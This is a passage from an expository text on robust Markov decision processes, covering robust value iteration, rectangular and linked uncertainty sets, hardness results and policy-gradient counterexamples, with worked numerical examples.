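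$$V(s)=\max_a\;\min_{p\in U_{s,a}}\;\sum_{s'}p(s')\,\bigl[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\bigr].$$

### Robust value iteration

The planner can solve the sa-rectangular equation by value iteration, with a minimization added to each sweep. For each state and action, it adds the reward to the discounted value of each possible next state and finds the lowest average of these sums under any distribution in U<sub>s,a</sub>. The state's new value is the highest of these worst-case averages across its actions. As in single decisions, sorting solves the minimization for probability intervals and L1 balls, and a line search solves it for a relative entropy ball.

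Suppose a machine earns 10 a month while it is good, and each month it becomes worn with a probability between 0.05 and 0.15. The owner can keep running a worn machine, which earns 10 but breaks it with a probability between 0.05 and 0.2, or pay 2 for a service that makes it good again by the next month. A broken machine costs 20 to replace, and the new one is good the following month. With γ = 0.9 and a first guess of zero, the sweeps go as follows:

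| Sweep | Good | Worn | Broken | Best action when worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | −20 | Run |
| 2 | 19 | 13.6 | −11 | Run |
| 3 | 26.4 | 17.8 | −2.9 | Run |
| 4 | 32.6 | 22.3 | 3.7 | Run |
| 5 | 37.9 | 27.3 | 9.3 | Service |
| Limit | 85.7 | 75.2 | 57.2 | Service |

If both uncertain probabilities were known to be 0.1, the best policy would be to keep running the worn machine. Starting from a good machine, that policy is worth 91.6 under the nominal model and 83.4 in the worst case. The robust policy is worth 90.1 under the nominal model and 85.7 in the worst case.

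Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ, as in an ordinary MDP. If two guesses at the values differ by at most d in every state, their discounted averages differ by at most γd for any action and any transition probabilities. Taking Nature's minimum and then the planner's maximum cannot widen that gap. When a sweep changes no value by more than ε(1 − γ), the values from before the sweep are within ε of the solution. Robust planning therefore needs about as many sweeps as ordinary planning, and the extra computation comes from solving the inner problems.

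The planner has to solve these inner problems again in every sweep because the worst next state can change. Suppose a move leads to either X or Y. X earns 1 only in the first period, while Y earns nothing in the first period and 1 in every later period. After one sweep from zero, X is worth 1 and Y is worth 0, so Nature favours Y. After three sweeps, Y is worth 1.71 and X is still worth 1, so Nature favours X from then on.

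### Nature as a second planner

When the planner's policy is fixed, Nature's problem of finding the worst case is an ordinary MDP. The states are the same, Nature's actions in state s are the members of U<sub>s</sub>, and Nature's reward is the negative of the planner's expected reward. Nature therefore has a stationary, deterministic optimal policy. Such a policy is a single member of U, so the same set of transition probabilities is worst wherever the process begins. This holds even if U isn't convex.

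Robust policy iteration solves Nature's MDP for the current policy, improves the policy against the resulting values, and repeats. In the machine example, suppose the owner starts by always running the machine. Nature sets the probability of wear to 0.15 and of breakage to 0.2, which makes the three states worth 83.4, 71.1 and 55.1. Against these values, servicing a worn machine is worth 73.1, so the owner switches to servicing it, and the next round leaves the policy unchanged. Each round multiplies the error by at most γ, but takes more computation than a sweep of value iteration because it includes solving an entire MDP for Nature.

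Satia and Lave noticed that the problem resembles Shapley's stochastic games, in which two players with opposite interests influence both the rewards and the next state. An sa-rectangular robust MDP corresponds to a game in which the players take turns. The planner picks action a in state s, and Nature then sees the pair (s, a) and picks a distribution from U<sub>s,a</sub>. Each period now contains two moves, so the discount factor per move is √γ. An s-rectangular robust MDP is more like a game with simultaneous moves. In Li and colleagues' version, the planner draws an action and Nature draws one of the candidate models, and neither sees the other's choice first.

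Players in a stochastic game can also observe each other's past choices and change their own over time, whereas in a robust MDP Nature normally chooses P once. Grand-Clément explains that this difference does not matter in the discounted turn-based game if each player's set of choices is closed and bounded. Both players then have optimal strategies that depend only on the current position, so neither benefits from remembering the past.

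### When the planner should randomise

With an sa-rectangular set, some deterministic policy is always optimal. Nature can choose the worst response to each action in advance, so randomizing over actions gains nothing. The same argument shows that the set need not be convex, because Nature loses nothing by choosing first.

With an s-rectangular set, Nature may have to make one choice that covers several actions, and the planner can exploit the compromise. A two-state example from Grand-Clément has γ = 1/2. The process starts in one state and ends when it reaches the other, an absorbing state that it never leaves. Action 1 reaches the absorbing state with probability p and action 2 with probability 1 − p; otherwise the process stays where it is. Arriving is worth a total of 1 by action 1 and 2 by action 2. Nature can choose any p from 0 to 1.

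A planner who always takes action 1 gets nothing if p = 0, and one who always takes action 2 gets nothing if p = 1. If the planner instead takes action 1 with probability x at every step, the start state is worth

$$v(x,p)=\frac{2\,[\,xp+2(1-x)(1-p)\,]}{1+xp+(1-x)(1-p)}.$$

For a given x, this expression moves in only one direction as p rises, so the worst p is either 0 or 1. At these two extremes, the expression equals 4(1 − x)/(2 − x) and 2x/(1 + x). The first falls with x and the second rises, so the planner does best where they are equal. That condition simplifies to x² + 2x − 2 = 0, so x = √3 − 1, or about 0.732, and the value is about 0.845.

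The least favourable p also happens to be √3 − 1. The two actions are equally good at that p, so a planner who knew p would have no reason to randomise. The planner randomises because a fixed action would let Nature move p to an extreme.

Value iteration reaches the same answer by solving a small zero-sum game in each sweep. Starting from zero, the value rises through 0.667, 0.810 and 0.838, while x goes through 0.667, 0.714 and 0.728. The exact x is irrational even though every number in the problem is rational, whereas an ordinary MDP with rational inputs always has an optimal policy with rational probabilities. This matters little in practice, because a planner can stop after enough decimal places.

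If Nature could choose p separately for each action, the set would be sa-rectangular. Nature would then set both chances of leaving the start state to zero, so treating one shared unknown as two independent ones would leave the planner with no guaranteed value. The planner may need to mix more actions when Nature can act more freely, but Grand-Clément proves that it never needs to mix more in a state than one plus the dimension of U<sub>s</sub>. Here U<sub>s</sub> has one dimension, so two actions are enough.

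When the set is only s-rectangular, the existence of an optimal stationary policy also depends on whether the set is convex. In the earlier three-state problem, action 1 leads from the start to the good state with probability p, and action 2 reverses the probabilities. Suppose p is either 0 or 1 and never changes. The best stationary policy is to choose between the actions with a fair coin at every visit, which is worth 2.37 when γ is 0.9. A planner who remembers the past can toss the coin once, learn p from the first transition, and reach the good state every time afterwards, which is worth 4.29. If the set is made convex by allowing every p between 0 and 1, Nature can choose p = 1/2. The planner then learns nothing useful from the first transition, and tossing the coin at every visit is optimal again.

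For closed and convex s-rectangular sets, swapping the order of the planner's maximum and Nature's minimum doesn't change the value. The minimax theorem for single decisions doesn't directly prove this, because total discounted reward is not linear in the transition probabilities. Grand-Clément proves it by applying a minimax theorem to the one-step problem in each state, where the objective is linear in each player's choice, and using rectangularity to combine the results across states.

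### Fixed or changing transition probabilities

If U is sa-rectangular, the planner's worst-case value is the same whether Nature fixes the transition probabilities at the start or chooses them again at every step. Nature faces an ordinary MDP when the planner's policy is stationary, so it gains nothing by varying its choices over time. The result also holds for convex s-rectangular sets, provided Nature chooses before seeing which action the planner has drawn. If Nature could see the action first, it could respond to each action separately, and the value in the two-state example would fall from 0.845 to zero.

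Without convexity, the two versions can differ. In the three-state problem with p equal to 0 or 1, the planner gets 4.29 if p is fixed, but only 2.37 if Nature can change p at every visit to the start state. The planner does worse when p can change because its past observations become useless. But the problem can also be easier to solve, because the planner no longer has to consider policies with memory.

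This result concerns the total discounted reward. The chance of a particular history can still depend on whether p is fixed or varies, as in the earlier example, where letting p vary raised the chance of reaching the good state and then the bad one. To reward that pattern, the planner would have to split the start state into copies that record the previous outcome. With a fixed p, the copies would share one unknown probability, so the set would no longer be rectangular.

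### Exact solutions

Value iteration gets close to the solution but may not reach it, so policy iteration is the natural candidate for an exact answer. Ye had shown that policy iteration is strongly polynomial for ordinary MDPs with a fixed discount factor, and Thomas Dueholm Hansen, Peter Bro Miltersen and Uri Zwick extended this result to turn-based stochastic games in 2013. In 2021, Bahram Behzadian and colleagues stated that this extension implied a polynomial-time bound for robust MDPs with L<sub>∞</sub> balls, which limit how far each probability can differ from its nominal value.

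In *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L<sub>∞</sub> Robust MDPs*, Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) prove that sa-rectangular robust MDPs with L<sub>∞</sub> uncertainty sets can be solved in strongly polynomial time when the discount factor is fixed. They point out that the known conversion into a game does not establish this, because it gives Nature one action for each corner of each uncertainty set, and an L<sub>∞</sub> ball can have exponentially many corners. Their proof instead tracks how much probability Nature moves between states. One step needs a bound on how many different orders of magnitude can appear among the results of adding and subtracting numbers from a list. Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think, independently found a stronger version of the general theorem behind that bound.

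A few months later, Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with L<sub>p</sub> Uncertainty Sets*, separated the planner's computation from Nature's. With n states, m actions and a fixed discount factor, the number of rounds robust policy iteration needs grows no faster than nm, whatever the shape of the closed sets U<sub>s,a</sub>. Each round requires evaluating one policy exactly. For L1 and L<sub>∞</sub> balls, Nature can do this evaluation by its own policy iteration, in a number of rounds that grows no faster than n³(log n)². Robust MDPs with either kind of ball can therefore be solved in strongly polynomial time.

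Other L<sub>p</sub> balls limit (Σ|change in probability|<sup>p</sup>)<sup>1/p</sup>. For these, with p a whole number above 1, the paper studies a yes-or-no question: is the worst-case value of a state at least some threshold? Answering it is at least as hard as deciding whether

$$a_1^{1/p}+a_2^{1/p}+\cdots+a_n^{1/p}\ge\alpha$$

for given whole numbers. This holds even if the planner has only one action in each state.

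The inner problem introduces square roots: when no probability reaches zero, the worst case over an L2 ball lowers the expected value by the radius times the square root of a sum of squares. If a start state leads to many states with different roots in their values, its value contains a sum of those roots. Comparing such a sum with a whole number can require high precision. For example, √99 + √101 is about 19.99975, which rounds to 20 at two decimal places. Asadi and colleagues describe the general comparison for square roots as a major open problem since 1976, with no known polynomial-time method and no proof that it belongs to NP. They also show that the threshold question reduces to whether certain polynomial equations and inequalities have a real solution, which a computer can decide using a polynomial amount of memory, though perhaps not in polynomial time.

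None of this prevents good approximation. A planner who only needs values to within 0.001 does not have to determine whether a value almost equal to a threshold is above or below it. Each sweep of robust value iteration multiplies the error by at most γ, and the planner can compute the roots to as many decimal places as the tolerance requires. Guaranteeing a percentage of the optimal value can be harder than guaranteeing a fixed margin, because an error of 0.001 is large relative to a value close to zero.

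The linear programme for ordinary MDPs does not carry over well to robust ones. The robust Bellman equation has a minimum inside a maximum, so its right-hand side is generally neither convex nor concave in the values. When each U<sub>s,a</sub> has flat sides, Grand-Clément gives an equivalent linear programme, but it needs separate variables for every deterministic policy, and there are over a million of these with 20 states and two actions in each.

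### Faster updates and software

Robust value iteration needs no more sweeps than ordinary value iteration, so its speed depends mainly on the inner problem. For an L<sub>∞</sub> ball over n next states, a general linear programming method takes on the order of n<sup>3.5</sup>L steps, where L is the number of digits in the input. Behzadian and colleagues replaced it with a sorting method, much like the one for probability intervals, that takes on the order of n log n steps. For 1,000 next states, n log n is about 10,000 and n<sup>3.5</sup> is about 30 billion, leaving out constants and the factor L.

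An even simpler method drops the requirement that probabilities cannot be negative. Let P̂ be the nominal transition probabilities, β the radius of the L<sub>p</sub> ball, and q the number for which 1/p + 1/q = 1. If the reward does not depend on the next state, the worst-case value of an action becomes

$$r(s,a)+\gamma\Bigl[\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')-\beta\,\kappa_q(v)\Bigr],\qquad \kappa_q(v)=\min_w\|v-w\|_q.$$

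The quantity κ<sub>q</sub>(v) measures how much the values differ across states. For an L1 ball it is half the gap between the highest and lowest values, and for an L2 ball it is the square root of the sum of squared deviations from the mean. The planner computes it once per sweep and uses it for every state and action.

Kumar, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*, use this formula to improve policies in small steps. The computation per step grows with the numbers of states and actions at the same rate as it does without robustness. With S states and A actions, they estimate that general convex optimisation needs about S² times as much computation for sa-rectangular sets and S²A² times as much for s-rectangular ones. In their experiments, updates were about 100 times faster than those of existing robust policy-gradient methods.

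The formula can be too cautious because it includes impossible models, in which some probabilities are negative. In the earlier L1 example with three outcomes, the correct worst case was −10.4. The formula gives −11 because it takes 0.4 of probability from the best outcome, which has only 0.3. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the enlarged set may contain absurd models and make policies unnecessarily conservative. The error disappears when the radius is small enough that no probability becomes negative.

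For s-rectangular balls, in which all the actions in a state share one radius, the penalty is also multiplied by the q-norm of the action probabilities. Splitting the probability equally between two actions halves the penalty for an L1 ball and reduces it by 29 per cent for an L2 ball. Splitting makes no difference for an L<sub>∞</sub> ball, which limits each transition probability separately and so lets Nature treat each action independently.

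The model checker PRISM accepts interval MDPs, and the Julia package IntervalMDP.jl runs robust value iteration on them using ordinary processors or graphics cards. The method suits parallel hardware because each state's inner problem uses only values from the previous sweep, so a sweep can update all states at once.

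## Planning when the uncertainties in different states are linked

A rectangular uncertainty set lets Nature choose the transition probabilities separately in each state, but many physical unknowns affect several states at once. For example, a warehouse robot may not know the friction of the floor, but that friction is the same wherever the robot goes.

Suppose the robot must push a crate across the floor and then stop at a loading dock. Let f be the floor's friction, scaled from 0 for the most slippery plausible floor to 1 for the roughest. A crate can jam on a rough floor, so the push succeeds with probability 0.9 − 0.4f. The robot can overshoot on a slippery floor, so the stop succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.4f. The probability of a delivery is the product of these two probabilities, which is 0.45 at either extreme and higher in between.

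The rectangular hull of an uncertainty set is the smallest s-rectangular set that contains it. In the hull, Nature can use f = 1 for the push and f = 0 for the stop, so the worst-case chance of a delivery falls to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If another route offered a delivery with probability 0.4, a planner using the hull would take it, even though the first route is better on every possible floor. The relative gap widens over longer tasks. The worst-case chance of five successful deliveries is about 1.8 per cent with a single friction coefficient and 0.1 per cent with the hull. The hull is the right set only if the friction at the dock can differ from the friction elsewhere.

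Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L<sub>p</sub> Robust Markov Decision Processes*, measure the excess by volume. They consider a ball that limits the total squared error across all the transition probabilities. Its hull allows every state to have the maximum error at once, and the ball's share of the hull's volume shrinks exponentially as the number of states grows. Similarly, a circle fills 79 per cent of the square around it, but a ten-dimensional ball fills only 0.25 per cent of its cube. Volume exaggerates the harm to the planner, though. If errors are small and 100 state-action pairs matter equally, the worst-case loss over the hull that allows every pair the maximum error is ten times the loss over the ball.

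### Why dynamic programming needs a rectangular set

The robust Bellman equation finds the worst case one state at a time. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, prove that rectangular sets are essentially the only ones for which this generally works. Grand-Clément later gave a version for optimal policies. The equation gives the optimal worst-case value over the convex hull of a closed uncertainty set, for all rewards, starting distributions and discount factors, if and only if that hull is s-rectangular.

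The proof needs only one-step problems. Set γ = 0, start in every state with equal probability, and take a policy that chooses all actions equally often. Apart from a constant factor, the policy's value under P is the sum over states of

$$\ell_s(P)=\sum_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,r(s,a,s').$$

The Bellman equation minimises each ℓ<sub>s</sub> separately and adds the results, while the true worst case is the minimum of the sum:

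$$\sum_s\min_{P\in U}\ell_s(P)\;\le\;\min_{P\in U}\sum_s\ell_s(P).$$

The two sides are equal only if a single P in U minimises every ℓ<sub>s</sub> at once. Grand-Clément and colleagues call this property simultaneous solvability. Because the equation has to be valid for all rewards, the property has to hold for every choice of the functions ℓ<sub>s</sub>. (To cover optimal policies as well, the proof adjusts the reward of each action so that choosing all actions equally often is optimal.)

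Simultaneous solvability implies that every linear function has the same minimum over U as over the rectangular hull. If the rectangular hull contained a point outside the convex hull of U, some plane would separate that point from the convex hull, so some linear function would be lower at the point than anywhere in U, which is a contradiction. The convex hull of U must therefore be rectangular. The converse is the earlier result that the Bellman equation holds for closed, convex, s-rectangular sets.

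In the robot example, the push is least likely to succeed at f = 1 and the stop at f = 0, so no single value of f is worst for both. If a rough floor were worse for both tasks, f = 1 would be the worst case in each state, and the recursion would give the exact answer. The recursion can therefore be exact on a linked set for particular rewards. The theorem shows only that it cannot be exact on such a set for all rewards, and does not rule out solving the problem by other methods.

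The theorem concerns the convex hull of U because some members of U never affect the worst case. Suppose there are two states and one action, and Nature picks a pair of probabilities, one for each state, from (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (½, ½). The last pair makes the set non-rectangular, since (0, ½) is missing, but it is never the only minimiser of a linear function over the set.

### Evaluating one policy can be NP-hard

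Without rectangularity, finding the worst case can be hard even if the planner has no decisions to make. Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Joel Goh and coauthors that starts from the Hamiltonian cycle problem, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a directed graph has a closed tour that follows the arrows and visits every vertex exactly once.

Each vertex of a given graph with n vertices becomes a state with a single action. Nature chooses the transition probabilities, which can be positive only along the graph's arrows. The probabilities on the arrows out of each vertex must sum to 1, as usual, and so must those on the arrows into it. The second condition links the states, because if one vertex sends all its probability to vertex C, no other vertex can send any there. If no transition probabilities meet these conditions, the graph has no Hamiltonian cycle. The process starts at a vertex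 s₀, and the planner earns 1 whenever the process is there.

Nature therefore wants visits to s₀ to be rare. If τ is the number of steps between visits, the value is 1/(1 − E[γ<sup>τ</sup>]), and

$$\frac{1}{1-\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{\tau}]}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma^{\mathbb{E}[\tau]}}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma^{n}}.$$

The first inequality holds because γ<sup>τ</sup> is convex in τ, so variation in the return time raises the value. The second holds because the condition on incoming probabilities makes the process spend equal time, in the long run, at all the vertices it keeps visiting. There are at most n of these, so the average return time is at most n.

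If the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle, Nature can follow it and reach the lower bound. Conversely, Nature can reach the bound only if τ always equals n. By a theorem of Garrett Birkhoff, Nature's transition probabilities are a mixture of deterministic rules, each of which follows the arrows and sends no two vertices to the same one. Under any such rule, s₀ lies on a cycle. If that cycle had fewer than n vertices, the process would sometimes follow it and return early, so the cycle must include every vertex and is therefore Hamiltonian. Evaluating the policy thus settles whether the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle. With five vertices and γ = 0.9, it has one if the policy's worst-case value equals the bound, about 2.44, and none if the value is higher.

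The set in this proof has many unknowns, but the problem remains hard even if all states share one unknown distribution. Grand-Clément found a proof of this with the help of ChatGPT, starting from the clique problem. A clique is a group of vertices in an undirected graph that are all joined to one another, and deciding whether a graph has a clique of a given size is NP-hard.

Nature chooses one distribution p over the vertices, and every next state is drawn independently from p. The planner's reward is 0 for a move between two joined vertices and 1 for any other move, including a repeat of the same vertex. The process starts in a separate state, and the first move has reward 0. With γ = ½, the weights on later rewards sum to 1, so the value is the probability that two independent draws from p are not joined.

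If Nature spreads p evenly over a clique of k vertices, two vertices drawn from p are unjoined only when they are the same vertex, which has probability 1/k. A theorem by Theodore Motzkin and Ernst Straus shows that no choice of p gives a lower probability than spreading it evenly over the largest clique. The worst-case value is therefore at most 1/k exactly when the graph has a clique of at least k vertices.

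### Policies that need memory

A list of a few candidate models avoids this difficulty, because the planner can evaluate a policy under each one. Finding the best policy is still harder than in an ordinary MDP, because the planner may need memory. In the three-state example with two candidate models, p = 0 and p = 1, the best stationary policy tosses a fair coin at every visit to the start, since favouring either action does worse under one of the models. It reaches the good state half the time, so its value is half of γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + …, or γ/(2(1 − γ²)), which is about 2.37 when γ = 0.9. A planner who learns p from the first transition gets γ/2 + γ³/(1 − γ²), or about 4.29. Knowing p from the beginning would give 4.74, only 0.45 more.

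In that example p affects a single state, so the set is rectangular, and the planner needs memory because the set is not convex. When states are linked, the planner can need memory even if the set is convex. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states, which can stand for wet and dry days. Each new day is wet with the same unknown probability p, between 0 and 1, regardless of earlier weather. Action 1 loses 1 if the weather changes the next day and earns 0 otherwise. Action 2 earns 1 if the weather changes and loses 1 otherwise.

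If the first day is wet, the best stationary policy takes action 1 with probability 2/3. It loses 1/3 a day on average whatever p is, for a discounted total of −3.33 when γ = 0.9. The rectangular hull, which lets p differ between wet and dry days, gives the same policy and value.

A planner with memory can follow that policy for two days, then bet every day that the weather will match the second day's. From the third day the average loss is p(1 − p), which is at most ¼, so the total is at least −2.66. Remembering more days could help, but no policy can guarantee more than −1.33, because that is the best total for a planner who knows that p is 2/3.

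In principle, an optimal policy with memory always exists. A planner who will accept a small loss can ignore the distant future. When γ = 0.9 and rewards lie between −1 and 1, the rewards after the first 44 decisions change the discounted total by less than 0.1. But 44 days of wet or dry weather have about 10<sup>13</sup> possible histories, so a planner needs some way to summarise the past. An unknown but fixed p acts like a hidden part of the state.

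### Dependence on the starting state

With linked states, the best action in one state can depend on the chance of having started in another. In an example adapted from Grand-Clément, only the first action matters, and a single unknown parameter p, between 0 and 1, affects two states, X and Y. In X, the better action is worth 1 − p for every p. In Y, action 1 is worth 0 and action 2 is worth 2p − 1.

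A planner who is certain to start in Y should take action 1, because p may be 0. Suppose instead that the planner will start in X or Y with equal probability and must choose a policy beforehand. Taking action 1 in Y guarantees nothing, since p may be 1. Tossing a fair coin between the actions in Y gives

$$\tfrac12(1-p)+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12(2p-1)=\tfrac14$$

whatever p is. Action 2 in Y does well when p is high, which is when X does badly, so it works as insurance. The insurance is useful only before the planner knows where the process starts. A planner who arrives in Y and plans again from there will drop the coin toss.

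So no single policy, even one that uses memory, is best for both starting distributions. Grand-Clément proves that, with at least two states and two actions, a closed, convex set must be s-rectangular if every choice of rewards and discount factor has a policy that is optimal from all starting distributions.

### Shared factors

Some linked sets remain easy to handle under extra conditions. In a factor model, also called r-rectangular, each state-action pair mixes r unknown next-state distributions w₁, …, w<sub>r</sub> in known proportions:

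$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{r}u_{sa}(i)\,w_i(s').$$

Nature chooses each factor w<sub>i</sub> independently from its own set. The proportions u<sub>sa</sub>(i) are never negative and sum to 1 for each pair.

Suppose each reward depends on the current state and action but not on the next state. The one-step value of action a in state s is then

$$r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_i u_{sa}(i)\sum_{s'}w_i(s')\,V(s').$$

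The worst case gives each factor the smallest possible average of V. This choice is worst for every state and action, so the robust Bellman equation is valid and some deterministic stationary policy is optimal from every starting distribution. The planner also solves only r inner problems in each sweep, one per factor. With 1,000 states, ten actions and five factors, that means five problems instead of 10,000.

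We can also treat the factors as additional states. A move from s first goes to factor i with known probability u<sub>sa</sub>(i), then to the next state according to w<sub>i</sub>. All the uncertainty now lies in separate factor states, so the enlarged problem is sa-rectangular, with a discount factor of √γ per step, as in the turn-based game.

If rewards depend on the next state, the worst w<sub>i</sub> can differ between state-action pairs, and the problem can be hard even with one factor. The clique proof and the weather example both use such rewards.

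Grand-Clément and colleagues show that, when rewards don't depend on the next state, every stationary policy has the same worst-case value over the factor set as over its sa-rectangular hull. The same holds when the proportions are also unknown, provided Nature can choose them separately for each state and action. A factor model can still be a good way to estimate transition probabilities from limited data, but it doesn't remove the excess caution that motivated linked sets. For instance, it cannot describe the robot's floor, because the worst-case chance of a delivery there is 0.45 and the hull gives 0.25.

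### Limits on how often Nature can deviate

A planner may believe that the nominal model is usually right and will fail only a few times. The "lightning does not strike twice" model lets Nature depart from the nominal transition probabilities at most k times along any history. To solve it, the planner adds the number of departures so far, j, to the state. If P̂ is the nominal model and U<sub>s,a</sub> is the set of allowed departures, an action with j < k is worth the smaller of

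$$\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\bigl[r+\gamma V(s',j)\bigr]\quad\text{and}\quad \min_{p\in U_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\bigl[r+\gamma V(s',j+1)\bigr].$$

When j reaches k, only the nominal term remains. The planner keeps the best action in each enlarged state. The enlarged problem has k + 1 times as many states as the original, so the extra computation is modest when k is small.

In the earlier machine example, Nature could raise the monthly chance of wear from 0.1 to 0.15 and the chance of breakage from 0.1 to 0.2. Limiting the number of departures gives:

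| Departures left | Value of a good machine | Best action when worn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.6 | Run |
| 1 | 90.7 | Run |
| 2 | 90.1 | Service |
| Unlimited | 85.7 | Service |

When Nature has two departures left, its best choice is to save them, because the threat of using them makes the owner pay for servicing. If Nature used one, the owner could go back to running the worn machine. The owner's policy therefore depends on how many departures have already happened.

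To use this policy, the owner has to know when Nature has departed from the nominal model. But the owner sees only that the machine broke, not whether the chance of breaking was 10 or 20 per cent. Grand-Clément stresses that this requirement is a major change from the usual robust MDP, in which the planner observes only states and actions.

Sets called k-rectangular extend the idea to problems with a finite horizon in which the process visits each state at most once. Suppose the planner has learned the transition probabilities for some of the states. The uncertainty set is k-rectangular if, whatever those probabilities are, the possibilities left for any group of remaining states form one of at most k sets. The planner adds a label for the current set to the state, which multiplies the number of states by at most k. An s-rectangular set has k = 1, because learning the probabilities in some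 states does not narrow the possibilities in others, and a limit of K departures gives k = K + 1.

If the robot's floor had ten possible friction levels, k would be 11, with one label for each known level and one for the time before the first move. A continuous range of friction would need infinitely many labels. Combining several rectangular sets can also make k large, because the planner may need a label for each combination of sets that remains possible, which is up to 1,023 labels for ten sets. Like the lightning model, this method assumes that the planner can observe the transition probabilities Nature has chosen, so a single crossing would have to reveal the friction exactly.

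### Policy gradients can get stuck

Projected subgradient descent works without a Bellman equation. At each step, it finds the worst-case model for the current policy, computes the small change in the action probabilities that would most improve the policy under that model, makes the change, and projects the result back onto valid probabilities. Each step is easy when the list of models is short.

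*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) refutes the claim that this method finds a nearly optimal policy for any closed uncertainty set, as long as the planner can compute the worst case. Several papers had made that claim, including an earlier one by Toshinori Kitamura. They relied on a property called subgradient dominance, which means that a policy's distance from the optimum is at most a constant times the improvement predicted for small changes to it. If that were true, the method could not stop at a bad policy.

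Their counterexample has three states, two actions and two deterministic models. The process starts in a costly state with probability 0.1 and in each of the other two states with probability 0.45. With γ = 0.9, always taking action 1 has a worst-case cost of 0.1, and always taking action 2 has a worst-case cost of 0.505. The second policy has the same cost under both models, and any small change to it raises the cost under at least one of them. Descent that starts there with a small step size η keeps every action probability within 3η of its starting value, so it stays near a policy whose worst-case cost is about five times higher than necessary.

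Changing the algorithm may not avoid this trap, because Kitamura and colleagues prove that finding even an approximate solution can be NP-hard for finite lists of models. Their proof is a reduction from 3-SAT, a version of the satisfiability problem, and covers every tolerance below γ³/(2(1 − γ)) for any fixed discount factor γ above zero. When γ = 0.9 and each step costs between 0 and 1, the total discounted cost is at most 10, and finding a policy within 3.6 of the best is NP-hard. The difficulty lies in choosing the policy, since the planner can compute any given policy's worst-case cost exactly in polynomial time.

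Linked costs can cause the same difficulty even if the transition probabilities are sa-rectangular, as when a planner must keep several kinds of cost below fixed limits in the worst case. Kitamura and colleagues show that even deciding whether some policy meets all the limits is NP-hard.

They also show that descent works under either of two conditions, provided the process can start in every state. Under the first, each policy has a single worst-case set of transition probabilities. Under the second, one of the worst-case models gives every action in every state at least as high a cost as the other worst-case models do, so an action that improves the policy under this model improves it under all of them. The second condition covers sa-rectangular sets and factor models with costs that ignore the next state. For s-rectangular sets in general, nobody knows whether descent always reaches the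 optimum, although value iteration solves such problems.

The guarantee is weak in practice. The bound on the number of updates grows like 1/ε⁴, so halving the tolerance ε multiplies it by 16. It also contains a factor of (1 − γ)<sup>−18</sup>, which is 10<sup>18</sup> at γ = 0.9. Descent may need far fewer updates on ordinary problems, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

For a convex linked set, the planner can subtract a penalty of (τ/2)‖P − P₀‖² from Nature's objective, where P₀ is the nominal model. A large enough τ makes Nature's problem strongly concave, so each policy has a unique worst case. But the penalty also changes the planner's objective, and a larger penalty gives the planner less protection, as with variational preferences.

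### A formula for linked balls

Descent over a continuous set also requires a way to find the worst case. Kumar and colleagues study this problem for a linked L<sub>p</sub> ball, in which a single radius β limits the combined error in all the transition probabilities. They treat the ball as a union of sa-rectangular sets, one for each way of assigning the state-action pairs radii b<sub>sa</sub> with ‖b‖<sub>p</sub> ≤ β. The adversary first chooses the radii and then finds the worst case for them.

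For any fixed division, there is a worst case that changes the next-state probabilities in the same direction k for every state-action pair and differs only in size:

$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\hat P(s'\mid s,a)-b_{sa}\,k(s').$$

The entries of k sum to zero, and ‖k‖<sub>p</sub> ≤ 1. Nature makes k positive for valuable next states, which lose probability, and negative for poor ones. Because the change has such a simple form, a standard matrix identity gives the policy's worst-case value in terms of the nominal model:

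$$J_{\text{worst}}=J-\gamma\max_{b,k}\frac{\langle k,v\rangle\,\langle d,b^\pi\rangle}{1+\gamma\langle k,v_b\rangle}.$$

Here J and v are the policy's nominal value and value function, d gives the discounted number of visits to each state, and b<sup>π</sup> is the average radius in each state under the policy. The policy's value function when b<sup>π</sup> is the reward is v<sub>b</sub>. Nature gains by putting its error budget where the policy goes often and by taking probability away from valuable states. The denominator accounts for how these changes alter later visits. When p = 2 and β is small, the denominator is close to 1, and Nature divides the budget in proportion to how often the policy uses each state-action pair. Over the hull, every pair would instead receive the full β.

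With S states and A actions, the search for the worst case now covers SA + S numbers instead of S²A, or 1,100 instead of 100,000 for 100 states and ten actions. In experiments by Kumar and colleagues, algorithms based on the formula did significantly better than brute-force search.

Nobody has shown that the remaining search is easy in general. It maximises a ratio of products, which can have several local maxima, and a search that stops at a lower one overestimates the policy's worst-case value. Kumar and colleagues argue that the standard NP-hardness proof for policy evaluation does not apply, because the proof needs a set with many linear constraints and the ball has essentially one. Their argument removes one reason to expect the problem to be hard, but doesn't provide a polynomial-time algorithm.

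The formula also requires β to be small enough that no probability in the ball becomes negative. If the nominal model gives any transition zero probability, no positive β meets this condition, because the ball includes models that make that probability negative. The machine example has this problem, since a good machine never breaks without first becoming worn.

Kumar and colleagues planned to improve policies by combining their evaluation method with subgradient descent, but they relied on the general convergence claim that Kitamura's counterexample refutes. The convergence guarantee would still hold for a linked ball if every policy had a unique worst-case model. Otherwise, the planner can check the result with two bounds. The best worst-case value any policy can achieve is at least the optimal value over the rectangular hull and at most the optimal value under any single model in the ball.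 If the policy's worst-case value is close to the upper bound, further search can improve it only slightly.

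## Updating a set of priors and planning with hidden states

A planner who remembers the past can use it to work out which prior is right, as in the two-model example, where a single transition reveals p. A planner with one prior updates it by Bayes' rule, but a planner with a set must also decide what to do with a prior that predicted the new information badly. This choice affects what the planner can learn and whether they will later want to follow their original plan.

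### Two updating rules

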